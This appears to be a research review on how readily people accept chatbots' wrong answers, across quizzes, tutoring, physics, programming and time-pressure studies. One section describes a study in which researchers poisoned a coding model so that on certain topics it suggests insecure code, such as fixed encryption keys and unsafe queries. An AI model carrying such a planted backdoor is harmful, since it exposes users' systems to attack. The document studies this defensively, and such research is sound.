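Shaw and Nave's scoring is also a problem because it counts surrender by the submitted answer alone. Someone counts as having surrendered if they work through the lily-pad puzzle, arrive at 24 days and then ask the chatbot to confirm their answer. So does someone who deliberately delegates the puzzle to save time, reasoning that ChatGPT usually gets such puzzles right. Even someone who opens the chat, ignores the reply and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded it. The 73.2 percent therefore measures how often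 people's answers matched the chatbot's wrong ones, and the share of people who stopped thinking could be much smaller.

Shaw and Nave argue that if people follow AI out of a rule of thumb that it is usually right, they should stop once feedback shows them that it often isn't. In the third experiment, people who received feedback and payment rejected wrong advice much more often, but they still followed it most of the time. Shaw and Nave treat this remaining acceptance as surrender. It could equally be a slowly fading rule of thumb, especially since seven puzzles give people little time to learn and the assistant was right about half the time.

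Shimabukuro, the editor of an online journal, makes a similar objection in an essay written with help from Anthropic's model Claude. He argues that Shaw and Nave say their idea differs from automation bias but derive no prediction that would distinguish the two. He also points out that the experiment could not have detected autopilot, because the puzzles are designed to provoke an immediate intuition. Both points are correct. But he goes too far in saying that the researchers never engage with the older "extended mind" thesis, which holds that notebooks and other outside tools can form part of a person's thinking. Shaw and Nave cite it and claim to go beyond it by modelling how people decide, moment by moment, whether to trust or override an AI, though they don't test that claim against the older view.

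A table in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the self, lists System 3 alongside similar ideas, including distributed cognition, which treats people and their tools as a single thinking system. It also lists an earlier proposal, System 0, in which AI shapes the information people receive before they start consciously thinking about it. Shaw and Nave's results would be the same under any of these descriptions, so their experiments give no reason to prefer System 3.

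Shaw and Nave compared the chatbot only with no advice, not with another source of advice, so they did not test whether surrender is a response to AI in particular. If it is, people should accept the same wrong answer, with the same rationale, more readily from a chatbot than from a classmate or a printed answer key. When the Capitol Forum host asked whether people surrender to human experts in the same way, Nave replied that AI takes little effort to use, never gets tired and is available at any hour. These are good reasons to expect people to ask a chatbot more often, but they leave open whether people scrutinise its answers less once they have asked.

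## How often do people accept wrong facts from a chatbot?

A person can check the lily-pad answer from the puzzle alone, but someone who doesn't know what pet a film character keeps has to look it up, guess, or trust whoever offers an answer. In most of the experiments below, people who neither knew a fact nor looked it up usually accepted a chatbot's wrong version of it. People did better when they had a source at hand and checked it, but many never checked.

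### Saying "I don't know"

Many experiments that plant errors in chatbot output force participants to answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline any of the six questions about visual details in films. Two of the researchers read the responses and counted a response as declining if it was blank, random typing or a statement that the participant didn't know. They counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

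In Study 1a (314 people), people working alone declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those who could consult an AI tool declined 6 percent. Study 1b (310 people) repeated the comparison with wrong answers recorded in advance, and the rates were 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. In three larger studies that followed, some participants earned money for correct answers, and they consulted the AI somewhat less when they could choose. The table leaves out these participants. In each cell, the first figure is for people without AI and the second is for people with it.

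| Study | How the advice appeared | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | on request, live | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b | on request, recorded | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2 | on request, recorded | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 3 | on request, recorded | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 88% |
| 4 | automatically, recorded | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |

In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now appear above search results. Declining fell by about as much as in Study 3, where people had to ask for the advice. Unpaid participants in Study 3 had asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so showing it automatically could add little.

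Across the three larger studies, unpaid participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right (9.2 percent versus 27.5 percent). If people had used the wrong replies only for questions they would otherwise have left blank, the number of correct answers would have stayed the same, so some people must have given the AI's answer to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

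A score of about 9 percent is close to what someone who copied every reply would get. That person would score about 11 percent on average, because two of the 18 recorded replies happened to be acceptable. One described the turtle in *Momo* as green, and the other gave the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* white shirts with blue trim, when "white" counted as correct. If the coders rejected the blue trim, the copying score would be about 6 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues counted correct and declined answers, not matches with the advice, but scores of 7 to 11 percent suggest that most people copied it on most questions.

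In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question, from 0 to 100. Without AI, average confidence was 29.6 and accuracy was 27.6 percent, so people had a fairly good sense of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10.0 percent, an overestimate of about 66 points. The equivalent overestimate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was about 26 points. The Study 2 averages may include ratings for questions that people declined to answer, where it is unclear what confidence in an answer would mean.

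The researchers suspect that the confidence question in Study 2 also encouraged guessing. Without AI, participants in that study declined to answer only 17 percent of the questions, about half as many as in Studies 3 and 4. Accuracy was about the same in all three studies, so people who decline such questions apparently have little chance of getting them right.

### Replacing ignorance and replacing knowledge

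The option to decline matters because a wrong answer can replace either a correct answer or an "I don't know." On 100 questions in Study 4, people without AI declined about 35, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. People with AI declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. Of the roughly 53 extra wrong answers, about 33 replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a correct answer. These are net differences between two groups, so they don't show what any individual did. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have seen only the 20 lost correct answers, because declined questions and wrong answers both count as not correct.

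Forcing people to answer also hides the difference. On a two-option question, someone who doesn't know the answer has to guess and is right half the time. If wrong advice then replaces a correct guess, the person appears to have lost knowledge they never had.

The two harms also have different consequences. A person who loses a correct answer would have done better without the chatbot, while a person who would have said "I don't know" loses the chance to look the answer up, ask someone else, or leave a gap that a colleague can see. This loss matters more for a nurse who is unsure of a dose, and would normally check it, than for someone taking a film quiz, who would have done nothing further.

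The 20 lost correct answers probably overstate the lost knowledge, since some would have been lucky guesses. A person who had never seen the films could sensibly guess several of the answers. The scoring rule accepted "a car" for the vehicle Monica drives and green, brown or blue for the turtle, and the correct pet in a film set in ancient Egypt was a cat. The recorded replies were more specific and wrong, naming three Italian cars for the vehicle and a monkey, a falcon and a dove for the pet.

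Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" responses can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that it was bad at film details, and a person who expects a good answer from a tool has little reason to write "I don't know" after receiving one. Filling gaps in people's knowledge is what a reference tool is for. The drop is good evidence that people readily take an answer when they have none of their own, but weaker evidence that they have stopped judging the answers they get.

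### Choosing a car

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with ordinary search on questions the model usually got right and one it tended to get wrong. The first experiment, in spring 2023, had 90 American participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and chose five times between two SUVs, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Fifty-one of them used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replied in prose and treated each query separately. The rest used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, which returned links.

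The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the instructions specified seats folded down. This made the 4Runner appear to have less cargo space than the other car, when it actually had more.

People using the language model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four choices, the language model group was correct 95 percent of the time and the search group 92 percent, a difference well within chance. On the fifth, 47 percent of the language model group chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of the search group.

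The tool gave 27 of the 51 people a wrong reply, and all 27 chose the wrong car. That is an adoption rate of 100 percent, though with only 27 people the true rate could be as low as about 87 percent. The 47 percent who chose the right car were the 24 people who received a correct reply, so none of them had an error to catch.

Whether a person saw the error depended on what they typed. Most of the people who asked once and got a wrong reply had pasted in the task's question, whereas those who asked once and got a correct reply tended to reword it. All 11 people who made four or more queries got correct replies. Exposure to the error was therefore not random, and the people who saw it may have been less careful, and so less likely to catch it, than those who didn't.

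In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Spatharioti and colleagues point out that the cargo figure in the wrong reply was abnormally small, yet nobody who saw it asked a second question about it. Users of the language model also rated its results as reliable as users of the search engine rated theirs. They had some reason to, because the tool had usually been right on the four earlier choices. Some participants did mention its lack of sources as a drawback. In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether coloured highlighting of doubtful figures would prompt people to check them.

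### When a source is within reach

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 917 people answered questions about news videos they had in front of them. The videos lasted from half a minute to nearly four minutes and covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. Two other groups could also question an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and had access to the same videos. For one of these two groups, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds but gave plausible wrong answers more than 90 percent of the time in the third.

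The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. In the deceptive round, people who hadn't watched it were right only about 20 percent of the time, about 30 percentage points less than people in the video-only group who hadn't watched it. Among people who had watched it, accuracy was 9 points lower for short videos and 5 points lower for long ones. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

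These comparisons understate the harm, because the assistant also made people less likely to watch the relevant part of the video. In the video-only group, people watched that part for about 75 percent of the questions. In the deceptive round, people did so for about 55 percent of the questions on short videos and 40 percent on long ones. For long videos, a rough calculation from these figures puts overall accuracy at about 77 percent with videos alone and 44 percent with the deceptive assistant. This 33-point loss is as large as the loss among people who hadn't watched the relevant part, even though people had watched it for 40 percent of the questions.

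People had learned to skip the video while the assistant was still reliable. Between the first and third rounds, the share who asked the assistant without watching the relevant part rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. Møller and colleagues stress that their result concerns a tool that fails after earning people's trust, not one that is unreliable from the start. A few people did become suspicious in the deceptive round, when 15.7 percent of answers about short videos came after a person had asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part, compared with 7.9 percent with the helpful assistant. For long videos, the figures were 13.8 and 9.9 percent.

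Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let people check a chatbot's answers with any source they liked. Their 199 participants answered six four-option questions with a reply from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the screen. The reply was correct for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the planted one was the *Anopheles* mosquito. A button opened Google's results for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

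Based on the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant using a neutral-toned chatbot gave the planted answer on about 35 percent of wrong-advice trials, with a wide margin of error of about 20 to 55 percent. This rate is much lower than in the film and car experiments, probably in part because of the experiment's design. Participants knew that software was recording the pages they visited, and having a search button encouraged them to look things up. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, which removed some of the participants who relied on it most.

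Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. People were no more likely to visit them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that the wrong answers didn't look suspicious. Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy either. This may be because the researchers deliberately picked questions on which online sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. They had first planned to reuse questions that earlier chatbots had failed, but current models answered most of those correctly, so the researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves.

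In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, the 77 people who planned the Copenhagen trip also summarised a 700-word scientific article with a chatbot's help. The researchers planted 11 small errors in the chatbot's version. For example, the article explained that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot wrote that it flushes out cells. Participants could catch every error by checking the chatbot's version against the article, which was open on the other half of the screen.

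The researchers then looked for habits that went with high scores, meaning that a large share of the planted errors survived in the finished text. In the trip-planning task, the people who kept the most errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the result. Those who kept the fewest pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. In both tasks, some people read the task page closely before turning to the chatbot, but nobody in the high-scoring groups did this. The scores depend on the length of the text as well as on vigilance, because a person who writes a short summary will keep fewer errors than one who writes a long summary, even if neither notices any.

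## Do students adopt wrong chatbot answers in mathematics, science and programming?

A wrong answer from a chatbot can lose a student marks on the current problem, and it can leave a false belief that loses more marks in the exam. Researchers who study coursework therefore want to know whether students copy the error, whether they notice it, and whether they still believe it on a later test without the chatbot. These outcomes do not reliably predict one another. A student who is short of time may copy an answer that looks doubtful, and a student who misses an error in a hint may have forgotten the hint a week later. Most of the researchers below measured copying or noticing, and few gave a test without the chatbot.

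### Errors in a statistics lesson

Li and colleagues planted errors in the replies of a statistics chatbot used by 177 learners. The learners could look things up and earn a bonus for reporting a faulty reply, but they had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. Learners who saw the errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent on the same problems for the group whose chatbot made no planted errors.

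The comparison group's chatbot gave correct help, so the gap of about 35 points combines the benefit of that help with the harm of wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's comparison of correct and wrong advice also combined the two, and on their puzzles harm made up only about a third of the gap. That share may be larger or smaller in statistics, where beginners depend more on whatever source they have. The study was also quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers did not assign people to groups purely at random. Other differences between the groups might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because one group's scores were lower by more than half.

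Some learners may also have doubted a reply without pressing the button to report it. Learners reported only about one error in seven but solved at least a quarter of the problems, so some must have got past errors they didn't report, perhaps by working from the textbook.

Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to succeed. People with a faulty chatbot became more confident in the puzzle and film experiments, but they were rating how sure they were of their answers. A learner can be sure of an answer because the chatbot gave it and still feel less able to do statistics.

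Learners who were new to chatbots or whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice scores was larger for women and for people who started with less knowledge of statistics. The two effects appeared in different groups, which is another sign that noticing errors and copying them need separate measures. The study divided only 177 people into many groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

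Surveys and interviews suggested why so few people caught the errors. Some learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already knew, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. Li suggests that teachers wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics and are revising for a test.

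The same team, Li, Song and colleagues (2026), then tested two changed versions of the chatbot in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, one that gave shorter replies and one that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but learners did not turn to other resources any more often. This makes sense, because a careful reader can spot a flaw in an argument without looking anything up, which is usually not possible with a false fact.

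The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty reduced adoption of its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Because it hedged every reply, correct or not, learners could not use the hedging to tell which replies to doubt. In signal detection terms, constant hedging should change people's general willingness to follow advice (c) but do little for their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′). Rejecting a wrong explanation also doesn't teach a student the right one. The researchers concluded that learners need a more credible signal, and that those who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material.

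### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach and colleagues ran a tutoring experiment with four groups of about 63 learners each. The learners worked through 12 problems on three topics, and each lesson began and ended with the same two questions.

Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always wrong. Both groups gained more than the group with no feedback. The group with errors in half its feedback showed no significant gain.

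Steinbach and colleagues think that the learners with consistently wrong feedback noticed something was off, so they spent longer on it and thought harder about the mathematics. Some of their other measurements fit this explanation, since that group spent more time and reported more confusion than the group without feedback, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time may have been worse off because they couldn't tell which half to doubt, although the researchers did not test this directly.

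Feedback that contains an error can still include correct steps, which may also have helped. Repeating the same questions could raise scores in every group, because people remember them and think about them in between, so it doesn't explain why two groups beat the one without feedback. But repetition does limit what the gains mean, since a learner can improve on a familiar question without being able to solve a new one.

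The result for the middle group may be noise. One group's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two gains are about the same size, so the experiment is only weak evidence that feedback with some errors is worse than feedback that is always wrong. The published summary also contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated it higher than the other two feedback groups did, but according to another, ratings fell as errors increased.

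These learners were much better at detecting errors than those in the statistics lesson. One reason may be that learners can check a mathematics solution by working through it, while they have to compare a false statement about a statistical concept with another source. The mathematics learners also had an easier task, because they rated the feedback as a whole instead of picking out a particular faulty reply. Learners who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognizing wrong feedback. The final questions came soon after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether any errors stayed with people for longer.

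### Physics problems

In physics, much of the evidence comes from 2023, when ChatGPT made enough mistakes that researchers did not need to plant any. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 students, most of them studying physics or engineering, four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. The researchers picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly. The students had 30 minutes, and 27 could use ChatGPT while 12 could use a search engine.

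The ChatGPT group averaged 1.04 points out of 12 and the search group 1.83. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret because both scored close to zero and the researchers recruited them separately. All the ChatGPT users took part in person, while nine of the 12 search users took part online.

The records of how students used the replies are more informative. Students took 62 percent of their final answers from ChatGPT. They could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and 47 percent of the ratings were good. Two physicists judged only about 22 percent of the replies correct.

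Krupp and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 57 percent, which they explain as the share of all replies that students believed and experts rejected. That definition cannot be right, because students rated fewer than half of all replies as good. The figure could be the share of replies rated good that were wrong or, with neutral ratings left out, the share of wrong replies that students rated good. Both readings fit the other numbers and imply that students rated somewhat more than a third of the wrong replies as good.

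Students approved of only about a third of the wrong replies but took 62 percent of their final answers from ChatGPT, so some of them probably submitted answers they doubted. One student described the approach as "I copied everything, I typed it in and that was it." Another told the interviewers that participants handed more of the work to ChatGPT when time was running out.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, measured whether students noticed wrong answers, not whether they adopted them. They showed about 100 first- and second-year students three questions, each with four answers labelled as ChatGPT's. For each question, ChatGPT had written three answers that were wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written a correct one. Students rated each answer's scientific accuracy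 and language on five-point scales.

On the easiest question, about rolling motion, the students rated the correct answer 4.03 for accuracy and ChatGPT's answers about 2.1 on average. The first-year students had seen this question and its solution a few weeks earlier. On the hardest question, about why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs it, one of ChatGPT's answers scored nearly as well as the correct one. Dahlkemper and colleagues suggest that it did well because it contained no plainly false statement and appeared to answer the question.

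These ratings probably overstate how well students would notice errors on their own. Students who read four answers to the same question, some of which disagree, know that at least one is wrong and have a correct one to compare the others with. At home, they usually see only one answer. The experiment also did not measure copying, since nobody had to submit anything.

Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. By late 2025, the latest language models solved physics problems nearly as well as experts, according to the literature summarised in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025). Students' expectations seem to have risen too. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), 79 percent of 52 physics students surveyed before a lesson on language models agreed that the models solve introductory problems accurately, and 54 percent agreed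 that they can accurately check a student's work for mistakes. For introductory problems, this trust is now mostly deserved, so students rarely meet errors they could practise catching, and researchers who want to study how students react to errors have to plant them.

### A school trial without planted errors

The best-known evidence that chatbots harm learning comes from a trial with no planted errors. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in the autumn of 2023. Teachers first reviewed a topic, and then each class practised it with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, a version set up as a tutor, or no AI. The researchers assigned classes to these conditions at random. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. The researchers repeated this cycle for four topics.

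Students with the standard chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI.

According to the Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?*, the standard chatbot answered the problems correctly only half the time. Its step-by-step method was wrong 42 percent of the time, and its arithmetic was wrong 8 percent of the time. Some of the lower test scores may therefore come from students who learned a wrong method and used it again.

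The researchers think it more likely that students relied on the chatbot too much. Students often just asked for the answer, and so missed the practice that the session was meant to give them. A chatbot that was always right could harm students in the same way.

The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the tutor differed from the standard chatbot in two ways. The researchers gave it the correct solutions, which removed most of its errors, and programmed it to give hints without revealing the answer. Either change could be why the harm largely disappeared. Steinbach and colleagues varied only the errors, and learners who received only wrong feedback still improved. That result makes the crutch explanation somewhat more plausible, though these learners received feedback on their own attempts and couldn't ask a chatbot for the answer. Researchers could get better evidence by checking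 whether students' mistakes on the test match the particular mistakes the chatbot made.

Students who had used the standard chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test.

Shaw and Nave's phrase "cognitive surrender" is now also used for this kind of learning loss. In an article from FutureEd, an education think tank, Rismanchian discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, and worries that cognitive surrender may be happening in writing and science as well as in mathematics word problems. Here the phrase refers to students who skip the thinking, which can harm them even when every answer they receive is correct.

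### Insecure code

Copying is easy to detect in programming because researchers can look for the planted code in the finished program. In the most direct experiment, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. To find out what happens if an attacker slips bad examples into a coding tool's training data, the researchers retrained a small language model to suggest insecure code whenever a request touched on certain topics.

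One group of ten described what they wanted in plain English and received a block of code, as they would from a chatbot. A second group had an autocomplete tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and a third had no AI tool. All the participants could search the web, and none knew about the planted code.

The developers had to encrypt users' social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up an internet address. The planted suggestions for encryption used a weak encryption mode and a fixed key written into the program, where anyone who reads the code can find it. The suggestions for the other two tasks put the user's text straight into a database query or a system command, which lets an attacker enter their own commands. In the table, the first figure is the share of developers whose finished code had the flaw, and the figure in brackets is the share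 who had it because they accepted the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | Chat-style tool | Autocomplete tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Across the four flaws, developers with the chat-style tool kept the planted code in 33 of 40 cases, or 83 percent. As with the tempting puzzle answers, this figure overstates the tool's influence. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool also wrote an unsafe database query, so the tool made no difference for that flaw. The other three flaws were much rarer without the tool, so it had a large effect on them.

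Across all four flaws, the code was insecure in 85 percent of cases with the chat-style tool and 42 percent without any tool. These figures are rough because each group had only ten people, so each developer counts for ten percentage points on any one flaw.

The autocomplete tool did less damage, mainly because most developers in that group began by searching the web for an example. The tool made no suggestion when they pasted in complete code, and those who typed out an example already knew what they wanted to write. Developers were more vulnerable when they got stuck. One had chosen a secure encryption mode, hit an unrelated error, and accepted the weak mode the tool suggested while trying to fix the error.

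### Did testing the code protect people?

It did not protect the developers in this experiment, because the planted code worked. All but one of the finished programs passed the researchers' functional tests. Several developers with the chat-style tool pasted in the code, checked that the output was what they expected, and submitted it. A program with a fixed encryption key encrypts and decrypts correctly, so running it on ordinary input does not reveal the flaw.

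Security experts did no better overall. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. In interviews, most of them knew about the general security problems but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the limited time. One expert defended against the unsafe database query and the unsafe system command. That developer also tried to generate a random encryption key, but ran into errors and used the fixed key the tool had suggested.

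Developers might take more care at work, where the code is their responsibility and coworkers may review it. Oh and colleagues asked participants to imagine they were building a real application, but each participant was paid $12 and the code was never going to be used. On the other hand, some of the security experts guessed the study was about security, which should have made them more careful.

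Experiments in which the flaws were not planted have given mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. These results match Nave's two signs of cognitive surrender, worse performance and greater confidence. But Oh and colleagues also cite a study of students in which Sandoval and colleagues found that an AI coding tool did not increase serious security bugs. An ordinary assistant suggests both secure and insecure code, so its overall effect depends on how its suggestions compare with what people would have written themselves.

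### Bugs that make a program fail

Students notice when a program visibly fails. Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Imperfect, Then What?*, watched 22 students use ChatGPT to build a web page that had to match a model page. The students could see their page update as they worked. The researchers counted 46 unhelpful replies from ChatGPT, and only one student made no attempt to work around a failure. Only three of the 46 replies contained faulty code or other errors, and more often the reply was incomplete or too long to follow. The count would have missed code that worked but contained a hidden flaw, because a reply counted as a failure only if it didn't help with the task.

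A beginner who sees that something is wrong may still not know whether the chatbot is at fault. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), one student was trying to fix faulty code from an exercise. After several failed attempts, the chatbot replied that the code had no errors, which made the exercise seem to have no solution. Another student passed an error message back to the chatbot and received a working program, but may not have understood what had been wrong with the old one.

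*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with planted bugs, based on the work of 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task to a chatbot, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and the chatbot wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the same model inserted a small bug, and the software showed students the first altered version that ran but failed the tests. One bug made the program count every negative number twice.

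The purpose was to teach students to read and repair AI-written code, so the instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. Students could edit the code themselves or ask the chatbot again, then run the tests to see whether the program passed. The software didn't tell them whether a failure came from a planted bug or a natural one, which often arose because the student had described the task badly.

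When the first reply in a session contained a planted bug, students succeeded at the next step 90 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a natural bug. The 90 percent combines two kinds of success. In about 62 percent of cases, students edited the code and got it working without asking the chatbot again. In another 28 percent, they asked the chatbot, which produced code that would have passed if the software had not inserted a further bug. These latter cases give little evidence of whether students had found the original bug. When students edited the code, they succeeded 92 percent of the time, typically by changing about four characters.

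Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge that comparing planted bugs with natural ones is not a fair test of difficulty. A planted bug appeared only after the chatbot had written correct code, so the student had described the task well and the program needed one small change to work.

These students repaired most of the planted bugs, while the professionals in Oh and colleagues' experiment kept most of the planted flaws. Skill can't explain the difference, because the professionals were more skilled. The warning that only the students received probably helped, but the tests seem more important. Every planted bug in the course made the program fail a test that a teacher had already written, so students knew there was an error and only had to find it. The professionals' insecure code passed every test they thought to run. Tests only catch the errors they cover, and people who rely on a chatbot to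 write code they don't understand will have trouble knowing which tests are missing.

The Auckland course also had no group without planted bugs and no later exercise without the chatbot. Students said the bugs gave them useful practice in debugging and reading code, and about half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. It is unknown whether they became better at catching errors that no test reveals.

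## Do hard tasks, time pressure or the user's knowledge change adoption?

Hard questions could make people either more or less likely to adopt a chatbot's wrong answer. People have more to gain from the chatbot's help on a hard question and more trouble checking its answer, so they may adopt a wrong one more readily. But they may also suppose that a question they find hard is hard for the chatbot too, and trust its answer less. Researchers have found some support for both predictions. Time pressure and lack of knowledge might have similar effects to difficulty, because both make it harder to answer alone.

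### The cost of checking

The first prediction rests on a theory that predates the wide use of chatbots. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefits. Solving the problem or checking the answer takes effort, while accepting the answer takes almost none, so people should check when checking is easy or when being right is worth a lot to them.

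One experiment tested the effect of difficulty using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right for 80 percent of the mazes, close to the 83.5 percent that people got right alone in a pilot. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10), and most often on hard ones (50 by 50).

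Some of this increase would probably have happened without the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept an easy maze only if all six people who tried it in advance solved it, and a larger one only if someone failed. A person who gives up on a large maze and guesses will pick the AI's wrong exit a quarter of the time, and the researchers counted every match as overreliance.

The better evidence for their theory comes from varying the effort of checking on the same maze. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could check it by following the line and looking for a place where it crossed a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced adoption of wrong exits on hard ones, where it saved the most work. Directions in words ("left, up, right") were no better than a bare suggestion, presumably because following them took about as much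 effort as solving the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

A question's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether people will accept a wrong answer, unless we also know how hard the answer is to check. A hard question whose answer is easy to check may be safer than a moderately hard one whose answer nobody can check. Blanchard and colleagues see a similar pattern in research on chatbots, where features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings do.

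Easy checking is not enough to stop people accepting wrong answers, though. Anyone can check the lily-pad answer in seconds, yet most people who got the wrong one from Shaw and Nave's chatbot still submitted it. Vasconcelos and colleagues could reply that unpaid participants gained little by being right. But people may also misjudge the effort involved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) studied 24 tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes, such as naming five Olympic medallists, and found that people overestimated how much AI helped with simple tasks. Someone who wrongly believes that asking a chatbot saves effort will ask even when the answer is easy to work out.

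People also seem to rely on AI more for harder creative work. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants came up with ideas after seeing examples written by AI. Among those who saw many examples and knew AI had written them, the rank correlation between a prompt's difficulty and how closely their ideas resembled the examples was 0.8, compared with 0.3 among those who saw as many but didn't know the source. The researchers planted no errors, and an idea has no correct answer, so this is evidence about borrowing from AI in general.

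### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, with 485 people. They gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 as long as they liked. Everyone had the chat window for six puzzles and worked without it on one other, which came at a random position in the sequence. The table separates the 315 frequent users, who opened the chat at least twice, from the 170 who opened it once or never.

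| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed correct advice, if they opened the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they opened the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users: correct with correct advice | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users: correct with wrong advice | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Rare users: correct | 51.5% | 34.0% |

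The time limit made people much worse at the puzzles, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit. The measured follow rates under the limit are probably too low, though. Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so someone who asked the chatbot and then ran out of time presumably counted as not following it. That would explain why people under the limit appeared to reject correct advice more often, which they had little reason to do.

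Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments fits this explanation. In it, participants adopted wrong advice about 80 percent of the time under the time limit and about 76 percent of the time without one. The 80 percent would match the 72.3 percent in the table if the pooled analysis left out roughly a tenth of the trials because the participant hadn't answered in time.

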